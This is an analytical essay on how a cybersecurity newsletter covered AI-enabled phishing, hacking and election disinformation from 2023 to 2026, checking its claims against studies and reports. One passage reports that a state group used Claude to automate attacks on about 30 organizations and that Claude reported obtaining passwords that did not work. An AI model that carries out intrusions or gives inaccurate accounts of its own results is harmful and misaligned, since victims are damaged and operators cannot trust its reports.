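Most of the attacks Gedeon covered did not need AI. *Microsoft under the microscope* (Gedeon, 2024) led with Russian spies who had read Microsoft executives' emails. They got in by trying common passwords on an old test account that lacked proper protection, and Gedeon wrote that the company "appears to have failed Cybersecurity 101". The same issue described a phishing scam in which hacked Facebook accounts posted "I can't believe he is gone" above a link that stole passwords.

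Evidence at the time supported only modest claims about AI phishing. Axios (2023) reported on October 24 that IBM researchers had found ChatGPT could already write believable phishing emails. In IBM's test, 11 percent of recipients clicked on the AI's email and 14 percent clicked on one written by human experts, but the AI took minutes to write its email, while the experts usually took about 16 hours. AI's advantage was speed and volume, which matter more to a criminal sending thousands of messages than to a spy writing one.

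### What four beginners could do in 2023

In June 2023, Atlantic Council researchers tested the other half of Joyce's warning, that AI would help unskilled hackers. They asked four people to spend a week on online hacking games, using ChatGPT for some levels and Google Search for others. Three had never written code and the fourth had three years' experience. In one set of games, the players had to find files on a remote server, and in the other they had to get hidden information out of websites. The researchers recorded how long each level took and how hard the players found it.

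DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* reported that ChatGPT helped players with simple commands, which they got much faster than by searching. It was much less reliable on harder problems. On one task it gave an answer with 25 of 30 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, so the mistake was easy to miss. One player spent more than an hour following a wrong answer and called the chatbot "kind of a false comfort". The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was not yet ready to guide beginners through an unfamiliar system.

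Four people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the model, GPT-3.5, was behind OpenAI's best. The researchers wrote that the test was worth repeating with newer models and that more accurate code would change their assessment. They saw the greatest danger in finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. At the time, OpenAI rated GPT-4 below existing tools for finding new flaws.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

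AI phishing has improved. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* reports a 450 percent higher click-through rate when attackers use AI. If that figure comes from the rates in Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, 54 percent for AI-automated emails and 12 percent for ordinary ones, the correct increase is 350 percent. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues found the same two rates in a 2024 experiment with 101 people, in which emails by human experts also scored 54 percent. A year earlier, Heiding's team had found that expert methods beat AI. AI had therefore caught up with skilled humans in a year at writing phishing emails, which most criminals do badly.

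Hacking changed more. In October 2025, Axios still described hackers as "on the verge of" launching fully automated attacks. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work. Much the same fault had misled the beginners in 2023, but experienced hackers could check for it.

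On May 11, 2026, Google said it had caught criminals using a "zero-day" exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believed AI had discovered and developed the exploit, the first such case it had seen, according to a Politico report summarized in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). The Atlantic Council's researchers had earlier called this danger likely but "not yet realized".

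DFRLab also warned that AI programs working unsupervised could let one person launch many attacks at once, and that less skilled criminals might need only simple programs that test systems for common weaknesses. Such programs could check thousands of companies at once for an old test account with a weak password, like the one that let the Russians into Microsoft.

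## AI at security conferences and in the 2024 election

The November 20, 2023, issue led with the Halifax International Security Forum, an annual gathering in Canada of military officers, diplomats, activists and lawmakers from democracies. Gedeon credited the reporting to Maggie Miller, who had spent the weekend there. AI came up in a panel on innovation and at some of the dinners and breakfasts. It had not been on the program since at least 2019, and the 2022 forum took place days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

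US Senator Mike Rounds, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee, told a press conference that all of his meetings that weekend had included "some element of artificial intelligence". But Senator Jim Risch, who was co-leading the congressional delegation, said he had not had a single conversation about it.

Rounds and Risch may both have been right. Rounds was one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, so people had a reason to seek him out to discuss it. Risch was the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, at a forum dominated by the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Miller concluded that AI "took a backseat" in closed-door meetings. The item quotes only Risch in support, but her other interviews also suggest this. A NATO official, for example, talked to her about how to pay the companies that had been defending Ukraine's networks for free.

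AI had a firmer place on such agendas a year later. Gedeon (2024) reported in *CRI looks to outsmart ransomware rivals* that the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a 68-member international group, would devote one day of its four-day meeting in Washington to AI.

### What officials said before the vote

The September 16, 2024, issue previewed Politico's AI conference, held the next day. Gedeon wrote that Miller would interview Cait Conley, CISA's senior adviser on election security. Heidi Vogt, the newsletter's editor, would ask Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco about the Justice Department's strategy against "AI-powered election interference", foreign and domestic. He expected them to assess the main threats, how much disinformation was reaching the public and what the government could do about it.

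Conley's assessment was less alarming than the preview's. "We do not believe generative AI is going to introduce fundamentally new risks," she said, according to *Washington sees AI everywhere* (Robertson, 2024), but she expected it to worsen existing ones, including disinformation. CISA had used almost the same words in a January factsheet that MeriTalk quoted. Conley made a similar statement on election night, when she said AI had increased the scale and sophistication of foreign influence operations without creating new security concerns, according to *CISA's Conley* (Livesay, 2024). The agency's forecast was consistent and, as far as anyone can tell, correct, but it would have fit almost any outcome short of a disaster.

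Monaco called AI "the ultimate double-edged sword" because it made things easier for "all sorts of malicious actors", and said the law would change over time. *Welcome to the global 'AI sovereignty' race* (Mui, 2024) did not quote her on the strategy that Gedeon had told readers to expect. Monaco had been more specific in August, when she warned the American Bar Association about "false information fueled by AI" and, according to MeriTalk, pointed to an AI-enabled Russian bot farm that the government had seized.

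Robertson cited reporting by Mohar Chatterjee that Congress was unlikely to pass any of its many bills on AI in elections before November 5. Biden's executive order did little about campaign deepfakes, so states passed their own laws. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 19 states that had done so. On the evening of the conference, California's governor signed a law that let courts block deceptive political deepfakes. A federal judge suspended most of it two weeks later on free speech grounds.

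Gedeon's short item of September 30 made a warning from Senator Mark Warner sound stronger by leaving out a concession. Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, had written to CISA asking for more help for state and local officials. Gedeon reported that Warner saw "AI-powered threats" as a key concern and that CISA declined to comment. In the letter, which Sen. Warner's office (2024) published, Warner also conceded that AI alone "has not changed the threat landscape observed in previous elections". He thought it had "supercharged" the existing threats, so he and Conley largely agreed.

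### The United Nations report

The September 16 issue also previewed the UN advisory body's report on AI governance. Vilas Dhar, the member Gedeon interviewed, wanted more of society involved in AI policy and warned against leaving it to technology giants and regulators alone.

The body published *Governing AI for Humanity* that Thursday, as Gedeon had said it would. One gap the report described was in representation. Seven countries belonged to all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none. Its seven recommendations included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office within the UN. It did not recommend a new international agency with powers of its own.

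The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Dhar got part of what he wanted, since companies and civil society can join the dialogue, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can require anything of an AI developer. None of the recommendations deals specifically with cybersecurity, though Gedeon had promised "wide-ranging implications" for it.

### Gedeon's own view

Gedeon rarely gave an opinion on AI in the newsletter, so the best source for his views is the interview with PEN America's Mina Haq. The September 16 issue advertised it as covering how AI was "making things better (and worse)", but the published version is almost entirely about how AI was making things worse. Gedeon gave reasons for optimism, but they concern the public, companies and regulators, and he described no way that AI itself was helping.

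He told PEN America he was worried that AI can tailor false material to particular groups or regions, and can produce so much of it that fact-checkers may not keep up. A correction may also come too late for someone who has already seen the fake. He named Russia, China, Iran, Israel and sometimes North Korea as the states behind such campaigns and said, without giving a source, that Russia and China were both spending more than $1 billion on theirs.

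On the other hand, Gedeon said that people had become much better at judging what they see online and knew that deepfakes existed, and that technology companies and the government were paying attention. He offered no evidence that people's judgment had improved. Awareness of deepfakes can also make it easier for a politician to dismiss a real picture as a fake, as Trump did in August 2024 when he falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. The Atlantic Council (2024) included the episode in its review of AI and that year's elections.

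Much of Gedeon's advice to other journalists came from Taiwan, which voted in January 2024 amid heavy Chinese disinformation. Reporters there, he said, corrected false claims without repeating them verbatim, explained who was spreading them and why, used charts to show how they spread, and taught readers how to check claims themselves. He warned that even mocking a conspiracy theory can introduce it to new people. This sensible advice applies equally to disinformation made without AI.

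Gedeon also used Taiwan as evidence that disinformation changes results, but it is weaker evidence for that because the candidate Beijing opposed won. Gedeon knew the election well, having written about it with Miller, but *Taiwan bombarded with cyberattacks ahead of election* (Miller and Gedeon, 2024) was mainly about hacking. Fortune (2024) reported at least one prominent deepfake, in which an American congressman seemed to promise more military support if the ruling party won. ARTICLE 19's *Taiwan transparency and savvy civic tech take on foreign information threats* supports Gedeon's account of the response, though it gives much of the credit to volunteer technologists, whom he did not mention.

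The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire told Democrats not to vote in the primary: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," according to SiliconANGLE's *New Hampshire Democrats received AI-generated robocall from Joe Biden* (2024). Gedeon incorrectly said that it gave the wrong date for the primary. He also described an Israeli government campaign that used hundreds of fake profiles to target more than 120 members of Congress. The New York Times, in a report reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, said the campaign cost about $2 million and focused on "more than a dozen" members. Both numbers may be right if Gedeon's includes everyone who received a comment. Gedeon said it was hard to know whether the campaign had any effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2024) reported that STOIC, the firm behind the campaign, had used OpenAI's models, and nicknamed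 the operation "Zero Zeno" partly because so few people engaged with it.

### The robocall and the fake videos

The robocall was the clearest American case of someone using AI to keep people from voting. It reached up to 25,000 people, according to the Munich Security Conference. A week after the first reports, Mui wrote in *The AI trust deficit* (2024) that nobody yet knew for certain who had made it or with what software. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, turned out to be responsible. By June he faced 26 criminal charges and a $6 million fine, according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Political consultant behind AI-generated fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire posts bail* (2024). A New Hampshire jury acquitted him a year later. The Federal Communications Commission had meanwhile ruled that a 1991 law already banned AI voices in unsolicited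 robocalls. Gedeon cited the ruling to PEN America as a sign that the government was responding.

Miller supplied the newsletter's most detailed item on AI in a foreign influence operation, for the September 3, 2024 issue, which Sakellariadis wrote rather than Gedeon. The item covered a China-linked group called Spamouflage. The research firm Graphika had found more than a dozen fake accounts on X and one on TikTok, posing mostly as frustrated Americans, and AI had produced at least some of their posts. One TikTok post mocking Biden got about 1.5 million views. Most of the rest got very little attention, and *Beijing's disinfo pinprick* (Sakellariadis, 2024) quotes Graphika's Jack Stubbs describing the group's usual work as "high volume, low impact". Stubbs also said his team now came across state-linked operations using AI about every other week. This supports Gedeon's remark about AI in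 the bot farms but gives little reason to think the bots persuaded anyone.

Gedeon's own election items were mostly about older problems. *Rage against the voting machine* (Gedeon, 2024) covered Elon Musk's call to abolish electronic voting machines and quoted experts who recommended checking machine counts against paper ballots. *Election's eve* (Gedeon, 2024), published the day before the election, led with a rush of false stories that officials and researchers had linked to Russia. These included videos that purported to show Haitian migrants voting illegally in Georgia and someone tearing up Trump ballots in Pennsylvania. Two more videos were made to look as if they came from the FBI.

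Gedeon attributed none of this to AI. Anyone with a camera and some printed ballots can stage a video of ballots being torn up. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, which tracks false stories, told him the timing was what mattered, because claims released just before a vote can spread faster than officials can rebut them. The same item reported that Meta and X had broken their own rules by taking money for ads claiming that elections were rigged.

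Experts had feared that realistic deepfakes would flood social media before the vote. Fake AI images did circulate regularly, but *Many political AI deepfakes are totally cartoonish* (Merica and Swenson, 2024) found that many were too absurd to fool anyone.

### How much AI mattered

The best-known count, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covers cases from elections around the world. In 39 of the 78, people used AI without trying to deceive anyone, for instance to translate speeches. According to the article, the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The collection includes only cases that journalists noticed, so it can't show how common deepfakes were, and those in private messages would be especially easy to miss.

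Companies' figures also suggest that AI had a limited effect. Meta said in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. In October 2024, OpenAI said it had disrupted 20 operations and deceptive networks that year. Four of the operations targeted elections, and none of the posts went viral, according to the Sun Journal's profile of Ben Nimmo, the company's lead investigator. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, said in the same article that Nimmo had "certain incentives to downplay the impact", and Meta has similar ones. Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion, however. Simon and Altay wrote in 2025 that "traditional sources of influence" had overshadowed AI, and Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, judged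 that AI had not defined the American campaign.

Romania is the main counterexample. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence reports of Russian interference. IVADO's *AI and elections* (2025) lists AI-generated posts and accounts among the methods used, along with some 85,000 cyberattacks on the electoral authority. But the accounts also spread ordinary propaganda, and IVADO says only that Russia "presumably" carried out the attacks with AI's help. The case shows that a court may annul an election over an online campaign, but not how many votes AI moved or whether the campaign would have failed without it. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote appeared days before the party's surprise defeat in 2023, and nobody knows whether it changed the result.

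Some harms would not appear in the election results. IVADO also describes deepfake pornography of five female candidates, which can discourage other women from running.

The newsletter continued to cover the subject after Gedeon left. USC's *Articles Related to Election Cybersecurity* (2025) lists a June 2025 issue by Dana Nickel, "AI slop spreads in Israel-Iran war". According to USC, Miller reported in March 2025 that the Trump administration had cut election security funds and that officials feared future votes would be "less secure".

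Researchers have also begun to study whether chatbots can persuade voters who choose to talk to them, a danger Gedeon did not raise with PEN America. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin and colleagues in Nature in December 2025, describes an experiment from the last months of the 2024 campaign in which more than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Harris or for Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than campaign advertisements usually have. The pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. The participants had volunteered for the conversation, and few people debated politics with a chatbot that autumn. By August 2026, Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* described millions of people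 using chatbots to look up and create election information.
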